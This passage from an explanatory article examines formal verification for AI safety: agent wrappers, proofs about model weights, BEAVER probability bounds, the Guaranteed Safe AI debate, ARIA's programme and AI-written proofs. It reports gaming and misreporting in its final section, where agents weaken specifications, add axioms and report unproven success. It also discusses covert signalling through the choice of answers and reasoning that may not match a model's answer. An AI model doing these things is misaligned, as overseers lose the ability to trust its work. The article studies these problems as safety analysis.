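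Tether may also raise false alarms more often in practice, because Sistla and colleagues refined their rules using runs from the benchmarks, and new tasks could differ from those. Some false alarms result from the method itself. For example, when a command searches every file on a disk, Tether has to treat the secret files as read by the agent. If harmful runs are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose ten of 10,000 runs are harmful and Tether blocks all ten. At the overall rate of 4.7%, it would also block about 470 harmless runs, so about 98% of its alarms would be false. People who see that many false alarms may start approving everything.

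### Narrow actions or a useful agent

If the complaints agent can only read, draft, flag and stop, engineers can define each action precisely, and the theorem covers everything the agent can do through the wrapper. However, the agent can't fix a bug or analyse a spreadsheet. Adding "run any command" to the list of allowed tools would make it far more useful. The theorem that every tool call is on the list would still be true, but it would rule out almost nothing.

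Tether keeps the shell but has a larger trusted base, because the proof depends on a tested translation of everything a command might do. A company can sometimes give an agent more abilities without a shell by adding specific tools one at a time. For a refund tool, the wrapper can limit the amount, the recipient and the number of refunds per day, and each limit is easy to prove. But every added tool takes more design and proof work, and the agent still can't handle tasks that nobody foresaw.

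The same trade-off explains why wrappers cannot guarantee truthful answers or safe advice. A program must be able to evaluate a rule on actions from the action, its effect and the wrapper's own records, as it can when the rule requires a file to be inside a certain folder. It cannot evaluate whether a reply is true in this way, because the same sentence, "We paid your refund on Tuesday", is true for one customer and false for another. Harmful advice is harder still to define, since a dose of medicine that helps one reader may injure another. Moon and Varshney therefore exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their theorem, and Mondl and colleagues note that Cedar can deny a tool call but cannot control what an agent says in conversation.

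A narrower action can make part of the problem suitable for formal proof. The company could offer the agent a "confirm refund" action instead of letting it write freely about refunds. The wrapper would then insert the amount and date from the payment records into a fixed sentence. Engineers could prove that the sentence always agrees with the records, but the agent could no longer explain an unusual delay in its own words.

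For free text, Sistla and colleagues suggest adding a trusted AI classifier that labels content and passes the label to the proven rules. The guarantee would then depend on the classifier being right. If it approved one in a hundred harmful replies, the wrapper would send that reply without breaking any proven rule.

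## Proofs about a language model itself

The proofs about wrappers hold for any model because they assume nothing about what the model will do. A proof about the model itself must account for its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its answers. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that such proofs are infeasible. Even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Computers also store weights as floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so conclusions from proofs that treat them as exact real numbers would be "completely irrelevant".

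### Rounding errors

Rounding can change the result of a computation. In single precision, a common floating-point format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0, because the format cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 and the computer rounds it to 2²⁴. In double precision the answer is 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives this example and notes that the order of operations also matters. The researchers built networks with a hidden behaviour that appears only when a computer uses a particular precision or order of addition. Every verifier they tested failed to correctly bound the outputs of such networks running on real hardware.

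Szász and colleagues designed those networks to mislead verifiers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also examined ordinary ones, using a certifier for image classifiers that checks a simple inequality:

```
margin > L × ε
```

The margin is the winning class's lead over another class, *L* is the most the margin can change per unit of change in the image, and *ε* is the size of change the certificate covers. If the margin is 3 and *L* is 5, no change of size 0.5 can alter the answer, because it moves the margin by at most 2.5.

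Murray tested three small networks trained in the usual way and found that rounding made some certificates false, but only for changes of about two millionths or less. A search of the certified test images found no false certificates for changes of the sizes used in practice, from 0.14 to 0.3. Murray then added to the networks huge constants that cancel out in exact arithmetic. This barely changed accuracy, but rounding errors grew about a millionfold, and at least 7.9% of the certificates for one network became false.

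Murray's own certifier adds a proven bound on the rounding error. It rejected all the false certificates and, on most networks, few of the true ones. So for small networks, engineers can close the gap that Hatfield-Dodds describes. A proof about real numbers still matters when nobody has tampered with the weights, although it cannot show that nobody has.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

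Size is the harder problem. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to reduce this problem by first working out how a model does its job. They trained very small transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. A computer can prove such a model's accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, but that proof is very long.

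The researchers then studied the weights. In a transformer, a step called attention sets how much each part of the input counts. In these models, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one lower, and the model copies whichever gets the most. The order of the numbers hardly matters. If the input is 5, 9, 20, 12, the 20 gets nearly 20,000 times as much attention as the 12, so the model outputs 20.

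This explanation allows a shortcut. Gross and colleagues proved that a model must be right about an input if it is right about a set of simpler inputs, each with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Far fewer of these exist. A still shorter proof replaces parts of the model with approximations and assumes that the remainder does as much harm as it could:

| Proof | Operations needed | Accuracy proven (average of 151 models) |
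|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also approximate parts of the model | 2 million | 70.2% |

The models' true accuracy is 99.9% in every row. The lower figures reflect what the shorter proofs give up.

That loss grows quickly in deeper models. Suppose a proof leaves an error of 0.001 in the first layer, and each later layer could at most double it. After 30 doublings, the proof has to allow for an error of about a million, even if the real errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors cancel.

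Later work has made limited progress. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), researchers studying networks trained on abstract algebra problems found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. However, people had to write a new proof by hand for every model and task. The 2026 paper outlines a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a second network trained to break down a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The test model, which could write simple stories, had 33 million weights, about 4,000 times as many as Gross and colleagues' models. The bound was too loose to rule anything out for the whole model and was informative only for single layers of one type.

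### What people have proven about larger models

The verifiers that handle the ACAS Xu networks have trouble with attention, because it makes every part of the input affect every other part. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) improves how verifiers handle attention and tests the method on small networks that classify handwritten digits. For networks that only had to tell 0 from 1, the share of images for which the verifier could prove that slight changes would not alter the answer rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits and changes of the same size, it rose from 0.1% to 1.2%.

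Long inputs are another obstacle because most verifiers take longer as the input grows. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, avoid this for small state-space models, which compress all earlier input into a fixed-size memory. One of their certificates covers a document preceded by any number of copies of a passage, even if an attacker makes different small changes to each copy. This certificate has no time horizon, but it applies to exact arithmetic, not the rounded arithmetic of a deployed model.

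Designers can also choose an architecture that is easier to certify. *LipNeXt* (2026) reaches more than a billion weights this way. A usable value of *L* in the inequality above is hard to get for attention, so *LipNeXt* combines information from different parts of an image by another method. Its certificates show that small changes to an image do not change its classification. Some kinds of proof are therefore possible for a model with a billion weights, but this result concerns a purpose-built image classifier and a very simple property.

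A different kind of proof works for a language model with about 33 billion weights. *Sable* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof that a particular set of weights produced a particular output, exact to the last bit. This could help a company whose supplier might replace a model without telling anyone. The company would still have to decide whether the model was safe, because the proof would be equally valid for a harmful answer.

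### Bounding the probability of a bad reply

The largest model for which these researchers have proven something about the content of its replies has 70 billion weights. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) did this by considering one prompt at a time. A language model writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER separately adds up the probabilities of replies that obey a rule and replies that break it, starting with the most likely.

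Suppose the complaints agent's replies are two tokens long and must not contain the word "approved". For one prompt, the first token is "Claim" with probability 0.7 and "Refund" with probability 0.3. After "Claim", the model writes "received" with probability 0.9 and "approved" with probability 0.1. After "Refund", it writes "pending" with probability 0.8 and "approved" with probability 0.2. The bounds on the probability that the reply obeys the rule then tighten as follows:

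| Reply checked | Its probability | Obeys the rule? | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0 | 1 |
| Claim received | 0.63 | Yes | 0.63 | 1 |
| Refund pending | 0.24 | Yes | 0.87 | 1 |
| Claim approved | 0.07 | No | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Refund approved | 0.06 | No | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Each acceptable reply the search finds raises the lower bound, and each forbidden one lowers the upper bound. The gap between them is the total probability of all unchecked replies, so the bounds are correct whenever the search stops. In practice it has to stop early, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁵⁰ possible replies of 32 tokens.

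Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with published weights, using prompts that combined ordinary requests with instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour. They called a prompt safe if acceptable replies had at least 90% of the probability, and risky otherwise. One test used 300 prompts and a rule against toxic language. For Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, BEAVER proved that 279 prompts were risky and one was safe, and left 20 undecided. For Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, it proved that 54 were risky and 142 were safe. Checking a prompt took about two minutes.

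The method therefore scales to large models, and it can prove that they behave badly as well as acceptably. But a model counts as "safe" here even if one reply in ten breaks the rule. The results also apply only to the prompts tested, to replies of at most 32 tokens, and to one setting for how randomly the model picks its words. Adding one sentence to the prompt changes all the probabilities, so the search has to start again. The bounds take the computed probabilities as given, though these can differ slightly on another chip.

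### Proof and statistics

Testers can also estimate how often a model fails by sampling replies and counting the failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent samples would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most about 0.1%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious formula, which gives an upper bound of 0.12%.

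Such a limit can be wrong by chance in up to 5% of tests carried out this way, a risk that a BEAVER bound doesn't have. But sampling works for long replies and for models available only through an online service, whereas BEAVER needs the model's internal probabilities.

How the samples are chosen is usually a bigger worry than an unlucky draw. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's replies to the same prompt at two levels of randomness and saw no harmful replies at the lower level and four at the higher. A tester who used only the lower level would have learned nothing about the higher one. Attackers cause a similar problem because they look for prompts on which the model fails, rather than drawing them at random from the tester's list. Even a correct upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate may not be reassuring, since a service that sends a million replies a day could still have 1,000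 failures daily.

The two methods can be combined. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random from a large collection designed to make models reveal private email addresses, and ran BEAVER on each. They concluded with 95% confidence that, for every model they tested, at least 42% of the prompts in the collection cause a leak more than one time in ten. BEAVER proves the result for each sampled prompt, and only the step from those 300 prompts to the whole collection is statistical.

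### Rules a program can check

BEAVER requires a rule that a program can check on a finished reply, such as that the reply follows a certain format, gives a dose between 0 and 50 milligrams, or does not contain a certain password. A company that runs its own model can fully guarantee such rules without proving anything about the weights, by adding a filter that checks every reply and blocks those that fail. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that this does not work when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can remove the filter. Proofs about the model itself therefore add the most when the weights are public.

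Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal definition. Their rule about toxic language relied on Detoxify, a trained classifier, so their proofs are about what Detoxify would accept.

Honesty is harder to define because it also depends on what the speaker believes. Someone who says something false but believes it is mistaken rather than lying. A formal definition for language models would have to specify which internal numbers amount to a belief, and researchers have no agreed way to do this.

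Some researchers hope to read such things from interpretable features. These features usually come from a simpler network trained to imitate part of the model, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows how fragile the readings can be. In one example, the strongest features for a request about growing a pathogen were about the pathogen. After a slight rewording, they were about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

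Ladner and Althoff also proved limits on how far stand-ins can differ from the layers they imitate, mainly in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They had to treat each layer separately because the verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". Even after they retrained one stand-in to be more faithful, they could prove for only two or three of its 20 strongest features that the feature would survive synonym substitutions. GPT-2 itself may be part of the cause, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases. Even a faithful stand-in might have no feature for the danger an auditor is looking for.

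To rule out hidden aims in general, engineers would first have to define every act that such an aim might lead to. They could define one forbidden act precisely, such as sending a password to an outside address, and try to prove that no input leads the model to attempt it. But that proof would rule out only that act, and it would have to cover every possible input, which nobody has managed for a large language model.

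Auditors can instead read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, but the answer may not follow from it. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 pieces of reasoning for each of ten programming prompts from two models. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed a security check, BEAVER still proved that the final answer was risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. Someone who read only the reasoning would miss this mismatch, but the figures don't show whether it came from an attempt to deceive or a careless mistake.

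## Proofs about effects on the world: the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

BEAVER can bound the probability that a reply breaks a rule, and a proof about a wrapper can show that an agent stays inside one folder, but neither result shows whether anyone comes to harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes guarantees about harm itself. It argues that rules about a system's inputs and outputs are often not enough, and that engineers should verify what the outputs cause.

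### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the AI, or each of its outputs, meets the specification in the world model. If W is the world model and S the specification, the guarantee is:

```
For every probability distribution that W allows:
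    P(the system's outputs lead to a violation of S) ≤ p
```

An ordinary proof is the case where *p* is 0. W can allow many distributions because some things, especially human behaviour, are too hard to predict. The model can then simply list what people might do, and the verifier has to check every possibility.

Suppose an AI controls the cooling of a vaccine store. S requires that the temperature never exceed 8 °C. Under W, the store warms by at most 0.5 degrees an hour with the cooling off, however often staff open the door. The store is at 5 °C, and the AI proposes to switch the cooling off for five hours while electricity is expensive. The temperature can reach at most 7.5 °C, so the verifier approves. It would reject a proposal for eight hours because the temperature could reach 9 °C, even if the store would probably have stayed below 7 °C.

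As in run-time assurance, the AI's size doesn't matter, because the verifier checks only the plan. But if someone wedges the door open on a hot day, the store may warm by a degree an hour and reach 10 °C, spoiling the vaccines despite the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
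|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because S must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: handwritten rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: a program that searches automatically for failures | 10: a proven bound on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

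"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" considers only verifier levels 8 to 10 strong enough. On the paper's scales, the proof that an agent reads files only in its workspace has a level 3 specification and a level 9 verifier. Level 9 requires a proven bound but not a readable proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how uncertainty about W weakens the guarantee. If W is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for *n* steps in W is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 99% for 100 steps, 90% for 1,000 and 37% for 10,000. Someone has to estimate ε from experience, because no proof supplies it, and this is hardest in the unfamiliar situations a powerful AI might create.

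### Could a machine prove that DNA is safe?

The most disputed example comes from an earlier paper, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which relies on proof because even a superintelligent AI cannot prove a false theorem. In the example, terrorists use AI to design a virus and hire a laboratory to make it. Proofs could stop them at several stages, including the laboratory, where "DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety".

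Taken literally, this needs a definition of "safe". Engineers would have to decide how much illness counts as harm, in whom and at what dose, and whether a sequence is unsafe if it is harmful only in combination with others. They would also need a world model that predicts which molecules a cell makes from the sequence and what those molecules do in different people's bodies. Dalrymple and colleagues include a similar example but describe its world model only as "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology". In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that such a proof would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body is, and the calculations would involve quantum chemistry.

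Omohundro has since said that the proposal was much narrower. The statement is a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to critics by another co-author of the 2024 paper. Omohundro had in mind a list of sequences that a biosafety board has approved, and a check that the machine makes nothing else:

```
Order(sequence):  if sequence is on the approved list
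                      then make it and add it to the log
                      else refuse
```

The property is that every sequence in the log is on the list. Engineers could prove it by the same induction as for the complaints agent's file log, without any biology. They would still have to assume that the board judged correctly, that the chemistry produces the sequence the software requested, and that nobody can bypass the controller. To guard against bypassing, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering.

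Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a machine that provably cannot make "certain pathogens", which would need a list of forbidden sequences. Such a machine would still make any sequence not on the list, including dangerous ones that nobody has listed. A machine restricted to an approved list could not make anything new, including most sequences that researchers might want to try. There are about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of just 200 letters, so a board could never approve more than a tiny fraction.

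Ammann suggests a check that requires far less biology than a model of the whole body. To infect someone, a virus has to enter a cell. A program could compare every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells and calculate whether any pair would let the virus in. If none would, the virus cannot infect people. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it would not cover a sequence that codes for a poison. Ammann acknowledges that the wider screening system built on this idea is beyond current capabilities.

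### Is the world model good enough?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) questions whether anyone can build an adequate world model. Scientists have no complete set of formal rules for biology or for much of the physical world. Dickson concludes that any proof will be about "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of that world.

Ammann replies that a model can leave out a great deal as long as everything in it is true. The vaccine store's model, for instance, gives only an upper limit on the temperature rather than predicting it. Ammann also cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned to play in a simulation. Its engineers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. This shows that a simplified model can be useful, but not that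 one can support a guarantee, because, as Ammann notes, the springs have no certified limit on their error.

Dickson also argues that a prover would need detailed data about the current state of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that perfect laws of physics would not be enough, since whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells. Ammann's answer is to use ranges of possible values. If the vaccine store's thermometer can be wrong by one degree, the verifier has to allow for the store already being at 6 °C. It then rejects a plan to switch the cooling off for five hours, because the temperature could reach 8.5 °C, but accepts a plan to switch it off for four.

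In this example, being cautious means paying for one extra hour of cooling at the expensive rate. In a model of the human body, the ranges might be so wide that the verifier would reject almost everything. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's reply, calls it "risible" to claim that useful conservative models are feasible. This criticism is too sweeping for engineered systems, since the proofs about trains relied on conservative models with a guaranteed minimum braking force. It is much more plausible for biology, where nobody in this debate has produced a useful conservative model.

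Hatfield-Dodds's main objection in the talk is that the proposal has "just moved" the problem of safety "around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time analysing the threats directly. Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least puts them in writing so that other people can challenge them. The book of assumptions for New York's Flushing line did this. Railway experts could judge those assumptions from long experience, but nobody has comparable experience of the effects of a very capable AI.

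The strength of the promised guarantees is also disputed. Dickson believes advocates expect to prove failure rates of 0% for complex systems in the physical world, when at best they could get guarantees over short periods. Ammann says a proof can instead establish an upper bound on the probability of failure, such as a 1% chance that a component overheats. Guarantees over short periods can be enough if a backup is always ready, as in run-time assurance. The vaccine store's verifier could check one hour at a time, provided restarting the cooling would still keep the store below 8 °C.

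Ammann would add a monitor that compares observations with the world model. With the door wedged open, the store would be at 6 °C after an hour, above the model's limit of 5.5 °C, and the monitor would restart the cooling. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims an unconditional guarantee about the world. But if the guarantee depends on assumptions, engineers have good reason to watch for signs that one has failed.

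A very capable AI might also use its choice among acceptable answers to send a hidden message. If 1,024 cooling schedules satisfy S, the choice of one can convey 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Ammann would require a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give it or decline. Many practical tasks have more than one good answer, so Ammann also considers a looser rule that limits the number of bits the choice can convey.

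Ammann restricts the approach to fields that scientists understand well and are not chaotic, such as power grids and supply chains. It is not meant for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular people do. This scope is narrower than that of the 2024 paper, whose examples include household robots, medical diagnosis and geoengineering to stabilise the climate. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to closed domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but to the need for rigorous guarantees on near-future AI when they argue that it is important. Ammann thinks that many narrow applications could together reduce the danger, especially by protecting infrastructure from attack. That may be right, but a secure power grid limits only some of the damage an AI could do.

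### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple was its first director, and Ammann now runs it.

According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, ARIA originally wanted to demonstrate a "gatekeeper" in areas where safety matters. A gatekeeper is a system that lets a powerful AI act only through verified outputs. ARIA hoped the demonstration would persuade people that powerful AI should be deployed only with a gatekeeper. It set aside £18 million for machine learning and sought uses in energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications, according to its page of funded *Safeguarded AI* projects. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to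 develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine British teams had received funding for work on applications by April 2025.

ARIA has since changed most of this plan. In ARIA's 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explains why it cancelled the machine-learning part. AI companies' models had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities ARIA meant to fund would probably appear anyway. ARIA moved the money into tools for writing models and checking proofs.

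It later also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, though existing projects could continue. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, says the original plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would not make dangerous AI openly available, which turned out to be wrong. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

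ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, sets out an eight-week cycle. Teams spend six weeks building and formally verifying a piece of software, then an independent team attacks it for a week. The last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. ARIA acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that the assumptions behind a proof may fail in use. The call also excludes attacks that deceive staff, exploit wrong settings, compromise suppliers or use physical side channels. ARIA estimates that the remaining attacks cause 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

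ARIA has chosen eight projects, which share £22 million. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code on millions of Android devices. At the beginning of December 2026, ARIA's programme page still described demonstrations as a goal. It reported no working gatekeeper and no results from these projects, the first of which were due to start in September. Its most concrete report on a physical application described preparatory work by a team on pharmaceutical supply chains, which had interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses.

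### Agreement on narrow proofs

ARIA's new targets are close to what its critics already support. In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to develop verified software, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Tegmark and Omohundro recommended starting with properties that are easy to specify, for example, that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. Hatfield-Dodds's objections also do not apply to a machine proven to make only approved DNA sequences, because the proof involves no biology.

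The two sides disagree about guarantees that depend on a model of people, living things or society. Even Ammann no longer proposes them for conversation or individuals' choices, so little remains of the broadest version of the proposal. The question is more open for power grids and supply chains, because engineers can measure them and may be able to prove useful limits on their behaviour. ARIA's cancelled funding round would have tested whether they can, and Ammann hopes to return to such systems as the tools improve.

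## What proofs cost, and what changes when AI writes them

ARIA and its critics both favour narrow proofs about software, but companies will commission such proofs only if they can afford the work. That work has five parts:

1. Stating the property: people turn a safety need into a specification and agree that it expresses what they want.
2. Designing the system for proof, for example by keeping the critical code small.
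3. Writing the proof, including intermediate steps such as loop invariants.
4. Checking the assumptions about hardware, data and surroundings.
5. Keeping the proof up to date when the code, tools or hardware change.

Proof-writing is the best-measured part of the work in industrial accounts, because the tools count proof obligations and engineers can time their work on the difficult ones. Figures for the other parts are scattered across projects. Those for New York's Canarsie line include the time spent formalising requirements, ClearSy recorded how much of its effort on the Flushing line went into reasoning and assumptions, and Dassault estimated its savings on later releases. The effort of designing a system to be easier to prove is rarely reported separately. seL4's developers simplified their kernel for this reason, but their published totals don't show how much effort that took. Klein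 and colleagues studied the effort behind seL4's proofs in unusual detail, but only for the initial development, and the proofs have since grown from 200,000 lines to more than 600,000.

### What the published figures cover

| Project | Size | Published figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris line 14 | 86,000 lines of generated Ada | 7.1 person-months | Guiding the prover |
| Roissy shuttle | 158,000 lines of generated Ada | 4.6 person-months | Guiding the prover |
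| Canarsie line, New York | On-board part alone larger than line 14's safety software | 55 person-months | Requirements, refinement, interactive proof and functional tests |
| Airbus | 3,315 C functions | About 36 person-months (60 developers × 12 days) | Training |
| Dassault | About 50,000 lines per unit | 1 person-month, then about 1 saved per later release | Setting up the analysis of simple properties, mostly value ranges |
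| seL4, kernel proof | 7,500 lines of C | 12 person-years | Proof that the code meets its specification |
| seL4, whole project | The same code | 25 person-years, or about $700 per line | Also research, new tools and abandoned work |

Dividing size by effort gives about 12,000 lines per person-month for line 14 and about 50 for seL4. The line 14 figure covers one step of the work, while the seL4 figure covers the whole kernel proof, so the gap doesn't mean the metro engineers were 200 times as productive.

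Costs per line are no easier to compare. A tool generated line 14's Ada, whereas programmers wrote seL4's C by hand, and proving that code never divides by zero takes less work than proving that it does exactly what it should. In *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014) put seL4's proofs at $440 per line, with $362 for correctness and $78 for security. Like Klein, they compare this with the $1,000 per line quoted for Common Criteria level 6, but that sum also covers designing and writing the software. Three of the six authors worked for General Dynamics, which sold products based on such kernels.

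Engineers may be able to predict how much work a proof will take from the size of its statement. Klein and colleagues found that the length of a proof tends to grow with the square of the number of definitions in the statement, and that effort grows in proportion to length. A statement with twice as many definitions would then take about four times the work, which favours narrow properties. The exact relationship varied widely between projects, and in a study of about 200 collections of proofs, the pattern held well for only about 50, many of them about software.

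None of these figures shows whether a proof was worth its cost. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Role, cost, and complexity of software in the real-world* that investigators can add up the cost of a software failure but have hardly anything to measure when no failure happens.

### From single functions to an operating system

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much proof work AI could take over. In "vericoding", a language model receives a formal specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. One task is to add two numbers stored as lists of binary digits. Off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a proof tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus find many proof steps automatically, while Lean needs more guidance. The three sets of tasks also differed,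 however. Most tasks involved a single function.

By February 2026, AI agents had written a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, but AI could not yet prove such a compiler correct, according to Lean's chief architect (de Moura, 2026, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*). Larger-scale proofs followed within months.

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, deleted the proofs of 4,257 lemmas in Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote new proofs for all of them in about 380 hours of model time, without expert help. Earlier AI systems had proved between 12% and 48% of other, mostly easier, collections. The model might have seen the original proofs in training, but it also proved 72 lemmas in Lean that had no earlier Lean proof. Experts had already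 stated every lemma, so the experiment measures only proof-writing.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved in SPARK, using GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8. Two encryption modules and a prototype of the SSH login protocol took about 16 hours of human supervision and cost €150 in model fees. One of these modules took six hours to supervise, whereas a junior developer had needed six weeks for a comparable one. Philipp estimates that the agents reduced human time by a factor of 20 to 40, but this rests on a single comparison. For most of the software, the proofs show only that it never makes a run-time error, which is much weaker than full correctness.

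The most substantial result concerns xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude agents to prove properties of its binary. They proved, for example, that if a user types `echo hello world`, the only possible output on the screen is "hello world" or one of a list of errors. This theorem holds for every interleaving of work across eight processor cores, and it also covers power failures. The proof exposed 11 bugs in xv6.

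The project took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus rented cloud machines. The agents produced 235 million tokens of output, whereas each PocketFlow run used a few million tokens in total. The subscriptions cost about 45 cents per line of kernel code, but that excludes the time of the two researchers, who recorded 6,058 prompts but not their hours. If both worked on nothing else, they spent nearly seven person-months, compared with 12 person-years for seL4's kernel proof. An exact ratio would mean little because xv6's proof covers several cores and a file system but not confidentiality, and proof tools improved greatly between the two projects.

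AI also seems to have reduced the effort of designing software for proof. Nobody had designed xv6 with a proof in mind, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little apart from fixing bugs. However, they had to design much of the proof's structure themselves. The agents described the file system in terms of individual disk blocks, which made the specifications unmanageable, until the researchers told them to reason about files and directories. Some agents worked for days without making progress because the researchers did not yet understand the problem well enough to state a clear goal.

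Money still limits which projects people attempt. In *A Star is Reborn*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote the engine of the PHP web language in Rust. They chose an old version because its 37,000 lines fitted their computing budget. Their proof covers only a core part of the language, and only how programs access memory, so it would still hold if the engine added numbers incorrectly.

### Accepting a proof from an untrusted AI

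Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 work. A proof checker similarly tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, so the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Kan and colleagues could therefore let the model retry a lemma up to 30 times without an expert reading any of its attempts.

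The checker is part of the trusted base, so it should be small, and it helps to have more than one. According to a Lean (2026) presentation, programmers have written independent versions of Lean's checker in C++, Rust and Lean itself. Isabelle, the tool used for seL4's proofs, can export a proof for a separate small checker. Philipp's SPARK proofs rely mostly on automatic solvers, which are much larger programs, so there is more code that has to be trusted.

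### What the checker cannot catch

A checker establishes that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms, but the theorem may still be useless. The blogger kirancodes, in *who watches the watchers*, recounts how ten AI agents built and proved a version of zlib, a widely used compression library. In simplified form, the main theorem is:

```
decompress(compress(data)) = data
```

Suppose both functions return their input unchanged. The theorem is still true and every checker accepts it, but the files don't get any smaller. The real library also passed a test suite, which is better evidence than the theorem that it compresses anything.

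Other theorems omit the behaviour that matters. In Philipp's SSH prototype, the agent swapped two inputs when computing encryption keys. No proof obligation covered their order, so every proof succeeded. The mistake became apparent only when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

For a time, xv6 had a theorem about crashes that proved almost nothing. It was meant to show that files survive a power failure, but it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded this flaw among many minor details in the project's notes, and the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

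Agents also changed the problems they were given. One struggled with a function that had an undetected bug, so it altered the code and added an axiom, a statement the checker accepts without proof. Others weakened specifications or redefined terms to make proofs easier. Philipp's agent told the prover to assume what it could not prove, then reported success.

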